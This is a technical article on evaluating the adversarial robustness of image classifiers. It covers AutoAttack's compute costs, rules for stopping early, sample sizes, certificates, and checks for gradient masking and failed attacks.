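The order of the attacks greatly affects the compute needed to evaluate a model with little robustness. The first attack usually fools an ordinary undefended network on every image, so the run ends after at most 200 passes per image.

The defence by Chan and colleagues is nearly as weak. APGD on cross-entropy lowered its accuracy from 93.79% to 2.06%, so few images were left for the later attacks. In the standard order, the whole ensemble takes at most about 270 passes per test image. Running Square Attack first would take 5,000 passes on each of the 71.43% of test images that it failed to break, or almost 3,600 per test image. Only then would the evaluator learn that the model had almost no robustness.

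When the first attack fails and the second succeeds, as on Pang and colleagues' network, which has very large logits, the run ends after at most 1,800 passes per test image. This is less than a third of the figure for the robust model.

### Measured passes and times

*Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured the passes, running time and success rate of AutoAttack after each component, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. The table gives cumulative figures for two of the paper's four models at ε = 8/255. One is an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, newer and more robust than the one by Carmon and colleagues. The other is a sparse ResNet-18 with the k-Winners-Take-All defence, which masks gradients.

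| After | WideResNet: success | Passes per image | Time | Masked model: success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 74 s | 64.3% | 22 s |
| Targeted APGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 556 s | 75.6% | 193 s |
| Targeted FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 1,258 s | 75.6% | 359 s |
| Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 2,449 s | 86.5% | 672 s |

These success rates count images that the model misclassified before any attack as successes. Melis and colleagues divide by all samples, and an independent score for the WideResNet confirms that the initial errors are included. Wizwand's *Image Classification on CIFAR-10 8/255 perturbation (test)*, a list of published results, gives this model a clean accuracy of 92.44% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 67.31%. If the 32.2% includes the initial errors, robust accuracy is 67.8%, close to the listed 67.31%. If it covered only images that an attack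 broke, robust accuracy would be about 60%. The first attack therefore broke only about 21% of the images, and the model had already misclassified another 7% or 8%.

On the WideResNet, FAB and Square Attack took 77% of the running time and broke no images. On the masked model, FAB also broke none, but Square Attack broke 109 of the 244 images that had survived until then.

Results on the other two models, a small PreActResNet-18 and a large vision transformer called XCiT-L12, were similar to those on the WideResNet. FAB broke one extra image on the transformer and none on the small network, and Square Attack broke none on either. The full ensemble took almost the same number of passes per image on both models, 5,792 on the small network and 5,755 on the transformer, but it ran for 548 seconds on the small network and 6,046 on the transformer. The number of passes is therefore a good way to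 compare attacks on one model, but predicting the run time in hours requires a short trial on the actual network and hardware.

Evaluators can also use these measurements to estimate the number of passes in advance. Melis and colleagues tested each of the three adversarially trained networks under both l-infinity and l2 budgets, and in all six tests, the passes per image divided by the share of images that survived came to between 9,800 and 9,900. More robust models therefore take longer to evaluate. An evaluator who expects a robust accuracy of 60% can expect to need about 5,900 passes per test image, or 59 million for the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

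Melis and colleagues also switched random starting points on and off, which changed the results for the adversarially trained models by about a tenth of a point, not always in the same direction. They report a similarly small effect for expectation over transformation, a technique for randomised defences that averages the gradient over several computations. The second finding is less convincing because none of the four models was a randomised defence. The technique also can't have averaged many gradients, since switching it on raised the WideResNet's count after two attacks only from 1,440 passes to 1,447.

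### The cost of a full evaluation

The next table scales the WideResNet's figures to the full 10,000-image test set and adds estimates for FGSM and PGD. The estimates use the same time per pass, about 0.38 milliseconds, and assume that PGD leaves as many survivors as APGD on cross-entropy did.

The last column comes from the public log of an AutoAttack run on one of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, though its FGSM and PGD figures are again estimates. The model's clean accuracy is 93.27% and its final robust accuracy is 71.07%. In April 2026, the top model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

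| Stage | Passes, WideResNet | Time, WideResNet | Time, model with public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and FGSM | 0.03 million | 11 seconds | 29 seconds |
| PGD, 20 steps, ten restarts | 2.9 million | 19 minutes | 49 minutes |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 2.0 million | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Targeted APGD | 12.4 million | 1.3 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Targeted FAB | 18.5 million | 2.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
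| Square Attack | 33.9 million | 3.3 hours | 13.2 hours |
| AutoAttack, all four | 66.8 million | 6.8 hours | 23.5 hours |

The log covers the full test set, so it is better evidence about rare successes than a run on 1,000 images. APGD on cross-entropy broke 1,937 images, about one per second. Targeted APGD broke another 282, about one every 44 seconds. FAB broke one image in 6.3 hours, and Square Attack broke none in 13.2 hours.

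Running PGD before AutoAttack takes more compute than it saves. On the WideResNet, PGD took 19 minutes and reduced the share of test images passed to APGD on cross-entropy from 92% to about 71%, which saves less than three of APGD's 12 minutes. PGD is useful because its convergence curve and the disagreement among its restarts can reveal a fault in the setup. FGSM is so quick that including it barely changes the total.

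Defences that use randomness take much more compute to evaluate, because a single gradient is too noisy to follow. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step of APGD and 20 forward passes at every step of Square Attack. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the model can undo the attack. They also dropped the targeted attacks and limited Square Attack to 1,000 steps. Even after these cuts, an image that survives every attack takes about 4,000 passes for each of two APGD runs and 20,000 for Square Attack, a total of about 28,000, which is nearly three times the 9,700 of the standard version.

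### Leaving out components

Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and keeping the full ensemble for when the evaluator suspects masked gradients. On the WideResNet, that would cut the run from 6.8 hours to about 1.5 hours.

The evidence for the recommendation is decent but narrow. If an attack breaks none of 1,000 images, it could still plausibly break up to 0.3% of a larger set. Croce and Hein's results also include models on which the other three attacks added much more. On one of Wang and Zhang's defences, for example, all four attacks together broke 426 more images than targeted APGD alone.

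The advice is also somewhat circular, because Square Attack is one of the best ways to detect masked gradients, and an evaluator who skips it may never have a reason to suspect them. Running it on a random sample of survivors solves most of this problem. A sample of 100 takes at most 500,000 passes, or about three minutes on the WideResNet. Square Attack broke 45% of the survivors it received on the masked model, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly reveal the masking. If it breaks none of the 100, the share of all survivors it would break is probably below 3%. That estimate is good enough to decide whether to run the attack on the rest, but not to use as a final score.

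Researchers with little compute already trim the ensemble in other ways. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) used a single consumer graphics card to test a new type of final layer for robust networks, which classifies an image by its distance from typical examples of each class. Wang used a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, cut APGD from 100 steps to 40 and left out FAB, but kept Square Attack. The shorter runs and the omission of FAB follow the code of Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the model at the top of RobustBench.

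The cost formula shows how much each cut saves. On the model by Carmon and colleagues, and assuming that the targeted attack still tries nine classes and Square Attack keeps its 5,000 passes, the total changes as follows:

| Evaluation | Passes per image tested | Total passes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AutoAttack, 10,000 images | 5,875 | 58.7 million |
| Without FAB | 4,267 | 42.7 million |
| Also with 40 steps instead of 100 | 3,493 | 34.9 million |
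| Also with 2,500 images instead of 10,000 | 3,493 | 8.7 million |

Most of the saving comes from using fewer images. Cutting the steps saves the least, because Square Attack accounts for 85% of the remaining passes and stays the same length.

Wang justifies the shorter runs by noting that vulnerable images usually break early and that extra steps rarely break the others. The shorter runs still miss some borderline images, and Wang puts the resulting scores about half a percentage point above those on the leaderboard. That small error is acceptable in an early comparison of designs because the shorter runs reduce compute by 85%.

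Sampling error is the larger problem. A robust accuracy near 70% measured on a random quarter of the test set can easily differ by 1.6 points from the figure for all 10,000 images. In Wang's results, a WideResNet-28-10 by Cui and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 92.9% on the sample, but Wizwand lists what appears to be the same model at 92.16%. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, so the sample was probably a little easier than average.

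Wang argues that the shortcuts don't affect comparisons between models, because every model gets the same treatment. This is mostly true of the sample. When two models are tested on the same 2,500 images, an easy sample helps both, and much of the error cancels out.

This reasoning is less convincing for the shorter attacks. Wang's new layer contains an operation that makes gradients unreliable, as the paper acknowledges, so the evaluation also attacks smoother stand-ins for the model and uses Square Attack. But 40 steps might be enough for an ordinary network and too few for one with a more irregular loss surface. The reported gains on CIFAR-10 are between 1.6 and 5.6 points, and an attack that is slightly weaker against the new layer could account for part of the smaller gains. Running the full-length attacks on the images that each version still classifies correctly would show whether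 it does. With 2,500 images, this would take a few hours at most on a network the size of the WideResNet-28-10.

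## When a low score makes further attacks unnecessary

An evaluator can stop as soon as the score settles the decision behind the evaluation. Each new attack either lowers robust accuracy or leaves it unchanged. If T is the level that matters and the score after stage k is already below it, then

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{true}} \le \mathrm{RA}_{k+1} \le \mathrm{RA}_k < T$$

and no later attack can bring the score back up to T. A score above T doesn't settle anything, because the next attack may push it below.

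The choice of T should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. If the purpose is to test a published claim, T should be the claimed robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation, the first of AutoAttack's four attacks alone refuted the published figure for 21 of the 49 models. Carlini and colleagues say that later papers should then use the corrected figure. If a later attack reduces a defence's robust accuracy from the claimed 99% to 80%, any comparison should list it at 80%.

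When screening candidates, an evaluator wants to drop weak models before running the slow attacks. The threshold T is then either a minimum required score or the score of the best model so far.

During training, a developer wants to notice a collapse in robustness early. In the run that Pan studied, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints. On a batch of 128 images, the number of correctly classified images would fall from about 56 to about 14, far more than chance would explain. The developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint without running AutoAttack.

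An evaluator who plans to publish a final score can stop early only if the score is already zero. There is no threshold below which further drops stop mattering, and other researchers may use the published score as a threshold in their own decisions. For the defence by Chan and colleagues, an evaluator who stopped after the first attack would have published 2.06%, about eight times the 0.26% that remained after all four attacks. An evaluator who runs out of compute after the first attack can still publish "at most 2.06%" and name the attack.

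### Checking the adversarial examples

A bug can make a model look weaker than it is, so the evaluator should check the adversarial examples before acting on a low score. The attack code should save every altered image, and a separate script should then do the following:

1. Load the original image from the dataset and confirm that the model classifies it correctly. Looking at a few images with their labels will catch labels in the wrong order.
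2. Subtract the original from the altered image and confirm that no value moved by more than ε, allowing about a millionth for rounding error.
3. Confirm that every value lies between 0 and 1.
4. Load the model again in evaluation mode, run the altered image through the complete defence and confirm that the answer is wrong.

This takes two forward passes per adversarial example, a tiny fraction of the computation the attack needs. The size check has to use the original pixel scale, because many programs rescale the pixel values before the first layer, and 8/255 on the new scale corresponds to a different change in the image.

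The attack must also stay within the limits stated in the claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claims robustness to l2 changes of up to 1.5. An attack with small l-infinity changes may reveal something useful about that defence, but it doesn't refute the claim if the changes exceed the l2 limit. Even small differences in ε matter. Some CIFAR-10 papers use 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314), so an adversarial example at the full 8/255 slightly exceeds their limit and doesn't refute their claims.

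Saving the altered images as ordinary image files can cause a false alarm because it rounds each value to one of 256 levels. Rounding keeps the change within 8/255, but it can move an image back across a nearby decision boundary. Saving the exact floating-point values avoids this.

A defence that uses randomness may misclassify an altered image on one pass and classify it correctly on the next, so checking the image with one fresh pass is not enough. Croce and Hein averaged their results for such defences over five runs.

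### How many images a rejection needs

An evaluator who wants to reject a model rarely needs all 10,000 test images. Suppose a paper claims 60% robust accuracy, and PGD leaves 90 survivors among 200 random test images, or 45%. The Wilson interval gives the range of full-test-set scores that fit this result:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

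Here p̂ is the share of survivors in the sample, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 38% to 52%. The claimed 60% is well above that range, so the evaluator can reject the claim.

The upper end of the interval, 52%, is also an upper bound on true robust accuracy, with the same confidence, because a weak attack can only make the score too high. True robust accuracy could still be below the lower end, 38%, because a stronger attack might break many more of the same images.

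Small samples are enough when the gap is large. The table shows the highest score that would still reject a claim of 60%:

| Random test images | Most survivors that reject the claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 46.0% |
| 100 | 50 | 50.0% |
| 200 | 106 | 53.0% |
| 500 | 278 | 55.6% |
| 1,000 | 569 | 56.9% |

These figures treat the claimed 60% as exact. If the original paper measured it on a sample too, the evaluator should allow for error in both numbers.

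The textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), also ends near 52% in this example, but it fails when samples are small or scores are extreme. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals did much better. They studied language-model benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to any test with right and wrong answers.

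If none of the 100 sampled images survives, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the score on all 10,000 is exactly zero. A better upper bound comes from the chance of drawing no survivors in 100 images, which is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ if the true share of survivors is p. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so true robust accuracy is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Rejecting a claim of 60% robust accuracy takes even fewer images. If the claim were true, the chance that an attack would break all ten images in a random sample would be at most 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000.

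These calculations assume that the evaluator chose the images at random and fixed their number in advance. An evaluator who recalculates the interval after every batch and stops at the first rejection gets many chances to reject a true claim. This matters a great deal when the interval only just excludes the claim, but hardly matters with 90 survivors out of 200, because a true score of 60% would produce 90 or fewer less than once in 50,000 samples.

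A random sample can also be unusually hard or easy. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reports that clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) was about two points lower on a 200-image subset of CIFAR-10 than on the full 10,000-image test set. The evaluator can detect such a sample by comparing clean accuracy on the sample with clean accuracy on the full set.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes a defence so slow to attack that its evaluation used 512 random images. For most of the older models in the comparison, robust accuracy on the sample was within 1.5 points of the published full-test-set figure, and the ranking stayed the same. All the models were tested on the same 512 images, however, so the agreement is mostly evidence about that one sample. Another sample of that size could easily be off by four points.

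An evaluator can also use a small attacked sample to estimate the score on the remaining images. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) does this with the logit margin, the gap between a model's two highest class scores. The method attacks 500 random images and finds the margin that best separates the images that withstand the attack from those that don't. It then counts the images in the full test set that the model classifies correctly with a larger margin. The estimates were accurate for models where a small margin reliably indicates that an image is near the decision boundary.

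That makes the method useful for deciding which candidates to attack first. But it produces no adversarial examples for the other images, so its estimate is not an upper bound and can't be used to reject a model under the stopping rule.

### Rejecting a candidate early

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a worked example of early rejection. They used an ensemble of attacks that an evaluator can pause after 4,000 or 8,000 passes per image and later extend to 12,000. The established model, by Gowal and colleagues, had gone through all 12,000 passes, while the candidate, by Maini and colleagues, had gone through only 4,000.

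At 8/255, the established model had a robust accuracy of 66.7% on 1,000 images, and the candidate had 36.0%. The candidate also scored lower at every other l-infinity budget. More passes could not raise its score, so an evaluator could reject it after a third of the full run. The remaining 8,000 passes did not change its score.

The saving is measured against a full run of the ensemble. AutoAttack used an average of 3,587 passes per image to reduce the candidate's accuracy to 35.5% at 8/255, so it would have led to the same decision with slightly less compute. The ensemble has the advantage of measuring robustness at every budget in one run.

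Scionis and colleagues write that no additional query can reverse the outcome, but this is true only if the established model's score stays at 66.7%, and that score is also an upper bound. If a new attack reduced it to 30%, the evaluator would have rejected what might be the better model. The ensemble contains only gradient-based attacks, so an established model with masked gradients would set an unfairly high standard for every candidate.

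The risk of a reversal is small in this case. AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, left the established model at 66.5%, and a reversal would require both evaluations to have missed adversarial examples for about 30% of the test images. If the gap were only two or three points, the evaluator should attack both models more thoroughly before deciding.

The rejection also applies only to l-infinity changes. Maini and colleagues trained the candidate to withstand l2 and l1 changes as well, where the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. With an l1 budget of 12, the candidate's robust accuracy after the full run was 40.3%, compared with 7.8% for the established model.

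Some pairs of models score too close together for early rejection. Two other models in the same study, by Cui and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, scored 67.9% and 67.8% after 4,000 passes, a difference of one image. The scores were the same after 12,000 passes, so the extra compute didn't separate them either.

When two models have fairly similar scores, testing both on the same images makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that under attack the established model still classifies 300 of 500 images correctly and the candidate 260, a gap of eight points. With a separate sample of 500 images for each model, the 95% margin of error on that gap would be about 6.1 points. If both models were instead tested on the same 500 images and both classified 240 of them correctly, they would differ on only 80 images, with the established model alone correct on 60 and the candidate alone correct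 on 20. The margin of error would then be about 3.4 points.

### Why early scores cannot rank models

You can reject a model based on early scores, but they are a poor way to choose the best one. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. The table shows the six that scored highest under AutoAttack's first attack, APGD on cross-entropy.

| Model | After APGD on cross-entropy | After AutoAttack |
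|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Zhang and Wang | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 59.53% |
| Alayrac and colleagues | 60.17% | 56.03% |

Zhang and Xu's model scored almost ten points higher than Carmon and colleagues' model after the first attack, but 23 points lower after AutoAttack. An evaluator who kept only the four highest scorers from the first attack would have discarded the two most robust of the 25 models and kept four that all scored below 37% after AutoAttack.

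Selecting the models with the highest early scores tends to favour those whose robustness the early attack overestimates. The more candidates an evaluator screens this way, the more likely a model with masked gradients is to rank first.

The stopping rule avoids this mistake because it compares a candidate's early score with a rival's score after the full evaluation. Suppose the evaluator had already run AutoAttack on the model by Carmon and colleagues, so that T was 59.53%. APGD on cross-entropy would have rejected 19 of the other 24 models. The remaining five, including the four that outscored Carmon's model in the first round, would have gone on to targeted APGD, which lowered all five below 59.53%, so none of the 24 would have needed FAB or Square Attack.

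The rule avoids the most attacks when the evaluator starts with a strong model, because a high T rejects more candidates early. A previous leader from a public leaderboard is a good choice, but the highest score from a quick first round is a bad value for T, for the reason shown in the table.

### Certificates

Certificates can end the search from the other side, because each one proves that no allowed change alters the model's answer on a given image. If L is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate, then

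$$L \le \mathrm{RA}_{\text{true}} \le \mathrm{RA}_A$$

The evaluator can reject the model if its accuracy under attack is below the required robust accuracy, T, and accept it if L, a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy, is at least T. More work is necessary only if T is above L but no higher than the accuracy under attack.

Interval bound propagation is one of the simplest ways to compute a certificate. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. For a layer with weights W and offsets b, whose inputs have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the outputs lie within

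$$W\mu + b \;\pm\; |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If the true class still has the highest score in the worst case at the end, the image is certified. This small example has two input values and a budget of 0.1:

| Quantity | Original image | Range within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Value 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Unit A = value 1 + value 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
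| Unit B = value 1 − value 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| "Cat" score minus "truck" score = A − B − 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The last range is entirely positive, so no allowed change can turn "cat" into "truck". But the range is wider than it needs to be. Its lower end combines the lowest A with the highest B, and these can't occur together. A is lowest when value 2 is 0.2, but B then reaches 0.4 only if value 1 is 0.6, which raises A. The true minimum is 0.3. If the last line subtracted 0.3 instead of 0.1, the calculated range would start at −0.1 and the certificate would fail, even though the true minimum would still be positive.

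Failing to certify an image does not prove that an attack on it exists, just as a failed attack does not prove that the image is robust. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied three certification methods to the same small network for handwritten digits at ε = 0.3. Interval bounds certified about 89% of the test images, while the other two methods certified 35% and 2%. The network had been trained with interval bounds, and a certification method usually works well only on networks trained for it.

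Zhang and colleagues proposed a training method that combines interval bounds with linear bounds, which are tighter but slower to compute. It produced the MNIST model whose certified robust accuracy is 93.32% and whose accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. Only 64 of the 10,000 test images have neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example, so for most purposes further attacks are unnecessary. The model certainly meets a requirement of 93%, and the 96.38% reported in the original paper is too high.

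Certificates also save compute during the attack stages, since no attack can break a certified image. The MNIST model classifies 9,838 unaltered images correctly and has certificates for 9,332 of them. An evaluator who computes the certificates first needs to attack only the other 506. Computing interval bounds takes about as long as two forward passes per image.

If an established model has certificates, evaluators can reject a candidate early without relying on the attacks used to score the established model. A candidate whose accuracy under attack is below the established model's certified accuracy is definitely less robust on those test images.

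For small networks, a complete verifier can settle every image by finding either a certificate or an adversarial example. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes one for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function and the worst case is easy to find. Interval bounds show that most units can't switch within the budget, so the verifier only has to consider both states for the rest. In one network, about 121 of 4,804 units per image needed this.

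The study had exact answers, so it could measure how many adversarial examples PGD had missed. The table covers four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained for a different budget.

| ε | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

PGD overstated robust accuracy by almost ten points at the largest budget. It was most likely to miss adversarial examples on images whose smallest successful perturbation was just within ε.

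Exact verification is much harder on networks trained only to resist attacks. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture took 136 seconds per image at ε = 0.1, compared with 3.5 seconds for the network trained for certification. The verifier also ran out of time on some images for the adversarially trained network, so it could only place robust accuracy between 92.79% and 95.79%. The networks on today's CIFAR-10 leaderboard are far larger.

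Training for certificates also lowers clean accuracy substantially on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, the best certified network by Zhang and colleagues had a true robust accuracy between 33.06% and 34.58%, so further attacks could lower the estimate by at most 1.52 percentage points, but its clean accuracy was only 45.98%. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack, with no proof that its true robust accuracy is close to the second figure. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where both are possible, but point out that a certificate covers only the images for which it was computed, not new ones.

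## When a high score calls for attacks beyond AutoAttack

Nobody can yet certify the robustness of the large networks that lead the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so when one of them scores high under AutoAttack, the evaluator has to judge whether the model is robust or the attacks were poorly suited to it. Some model features weaken all four attacks at once, and most of these features are easy to detect.

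### Warning signs

The clearest sign that a model needs stronger attacks is a black-box attack that breaks images the white-box attacks could not. A white-box attacker has the gradients as well as the outputs, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, the gradients are misleading, as they are on the k-Winners-Take-All defence. Square Attack is only a random search, so a better attack would probably break more images. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on k-Winners-Take-All from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40%.

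Another sign is a gradient of exactly zero, which appears when some step in the model is flat almost everywhere, such as rounding each pixel to a few levels. A tiny change to the input then leaves the output unchanged, and a slightly larger one makes it jump. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended network with a final step that rounds its class scores extremely finely. The rounding hardly changes the labels, so the model is as vulnerable as before, but the gradients an attack computes are all zero.

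AutoAttack could greatly overestimate the robustness of a model with the rounding step. On the defence by Chan and colleagues, Square Attack alone left 71.43% robust accuracy, while all four attacks together left 0.26%. If someone added the rounding step to that defence, the three gradient-based attacks would find almost no adversarial examples, and AutoAttack would report about 71% robust accuracy. The model would still have practically no robustness, because an attacker who knew about the rounding step could leave it out while searching.

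A model with random components gives different outputs and gradients each time it runs. As a result, successive steps of a gradient-based attack partly cancel out.

Finally, some defences run an optimisation loop on every input at inference. They may, for example, adjust an image over many steps before classifying it. Computing the exact gradient requires backpropagating through every step, which takes a lot of time and memory. Evaluators are therefore tempted to approximate the gradient or ignore the loop, and the attack then follows the wrong direction.

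### RobustBench's entry rules and AutoAttack's warnings

The RobustBench leaderboard avoids most of these problems by restricting entry. A model must generally have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation loop at inference. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard evaluation works reliably on models that break these rules. They also argue that such defences, unless certified, mostly obstruct gradient attacks without adding much robustness. They accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and promise to relax them if reliable tests appear.

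A model can satisfy all three rules and still make gradient-based attacks overestimate its robustness, as k-Winners-Take-All does. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images on the full CIFAR-10 test set) after the gradient-based attacks have run. When Croce and colleagues described the warning, k-Winners-Take-All was the only leaderboard entry that had triggered it. Since September 2021, AutoAttack has also warned about models that break the entry rules.

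These warnings take no extra effort, and an evaluator should never ignore one. But the Square Attack warning appears only if Square Attack succeeds, and Square Attack may fail on the same model as the gradient attacks. The warning also comes at the end of the slowest part of the evaluation.

### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes six faults to look for in an attack's progress, each with an automatic check and a remedy.

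| Fault | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model has no usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the software returns an error | Use a stand-in gradient (BPDA) |
| The gradient is too noisy to follow | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | Average over many nearby points or runs |
| The attack discards a success | The final image is classified correctly, but an earlier one was not | Return the best image found |
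| The attack has not converged | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | The altered image fools a simplified model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The evaluator runs the first two checks on a few random images before the attack, because either fault would make a full run useless, and runs the next three after it. If the attack still fails for no visible reason, the evaluator removes the perturbation limit on a few images, which is one of the consistency tests from the start of the evaluation. Pintor and colleagues used ten images for each check that needs only a sample.

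The PGD implementations in four widely used attack libraries could discard a successful adversarial example, because they returned the last image of the run even if the model classified it correctly and had misclassified an earlier one.

They then re-evaluated seven defences on 100 test images each. The "APGD" column gives the lower of two scores from AutoAttack's step-size method, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using the DLR loss.

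| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original attack | APGD | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy gradients | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Noisy gradients | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | Tiny gradients, no convergence | 77% | 3% | 1% |
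| JPEG compression | Ignored the compression step | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 3% |

APGD would have exposed four of the seven defences without any diagnosis, but it left accuracy far too high on the other three. It could not run through the JPEG compression step, so Pintor and colleagues attacked the network without that step and tested the resulting images on the full defence.

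The results also show that the DLR loss, which AutoAttack uses because cross-entropy fails on large logits, can fail too. On Deep Neural Rejection, APGD left 20% robust accuracy with DLR and 2% with cross-entropy. That model tends to give every class nearly the same score, which makes the denominator of DLR extremely small. This is a good reason to keep both losses in the ensemble.

None of the checks detected a problem in the evaluations of an undefended network, which scored 0%, or an ordinary adversarially trained one, which scored 48%. But when Pintor and colleagues tested six newer robust models with APGD, the attack without a perturbation limit failed on some images for every model. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

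That conclusion seems too strong. One of the six was the model by Carmon and colleagues, where the unlimited attack failed on three or four images out of ten. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, ran an automated search for better attacks on that model, and its robust accuracy fell only from 59.53% to 59.51%. An unlimited attack probably gets stuck in regions far from the original image that an ordinary attack never reaches.

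On a model by Stutz and colleagues, however, the unlimited attack failed on all ten images. Yao and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of what appears to be the same defence to 26.87%, from 77.64% under AutoAttack. Failure on every image is therefore a serious warning, though a few failures are only weak evidence of a problem.

### Planting adversarial examples

An evaluator can also test an attack on a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

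1. Make many random altered copies of the image well inside the perturbation budget, and one or more at its very edge.
2. Run all the copies through the network up to its last layer and record the features, the numbers that the last layer receives.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. The original and the inner copies belong to one class, and the edge copies to the other. If the new layer can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
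4. Run the original attack on the modified model. It succeeds if it finds any image within the budget that falls in the second class.
5. Try about as many random perturbations as the attack made queries, to see how easy the problem was.

Only the last layer changes, so a component that masks gradients will usually mask them in the modified model too. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits fall in the same range as the old layer's, since very large or small logits can make a weak attack fail. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

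The published evaluations of eleven out of thirteen defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The other two had no known break, so they are better evidence of what the test can do.

A defence by Sarkar and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted adversarial example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left batch normalization in training mode. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example and lowered the real defence's accuracy to 1% or less.

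The other, by Yang and colleagues, adds a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so the test needs two versions. In the regular version, the planted example must get past the detector. However, the detector may reject very little in this artificial problem, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. In the inverted version, the planted example must therefore be one that the detector rejects. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

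Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected images that the model had misclassified. The test cannot reveal this error because the modified model classifies every original image correctly. The other evaluated a defence by Zhang and Wang. Random perturbations alone found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, so the problem was too easy to show anything about the attack.

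The method's main weakness is that its result depends on how hard the test is. The evaluator can make the test harder by training the new layer on more inner copies, or by moving its decision boundary closer to the planted example. Zimmermann and colleagues moved the boundary when they tested a defence by Mustafa and colleagues. As the test got harder, PGD and APGD succeeded less often, while FAB still found every planted example. The attacks ranked similarly against the real defence, which had 32.32% robust accuracy under PGD, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB.

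They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack passes. An evaluator who wants to pass can make the test much easier, so a result means little unless it is reported with the success rate of random perturbations. An attack that succeeds on 98% of images shows some strength if random search succeeds on 5%, but almost none if random search succeeds on 90%.

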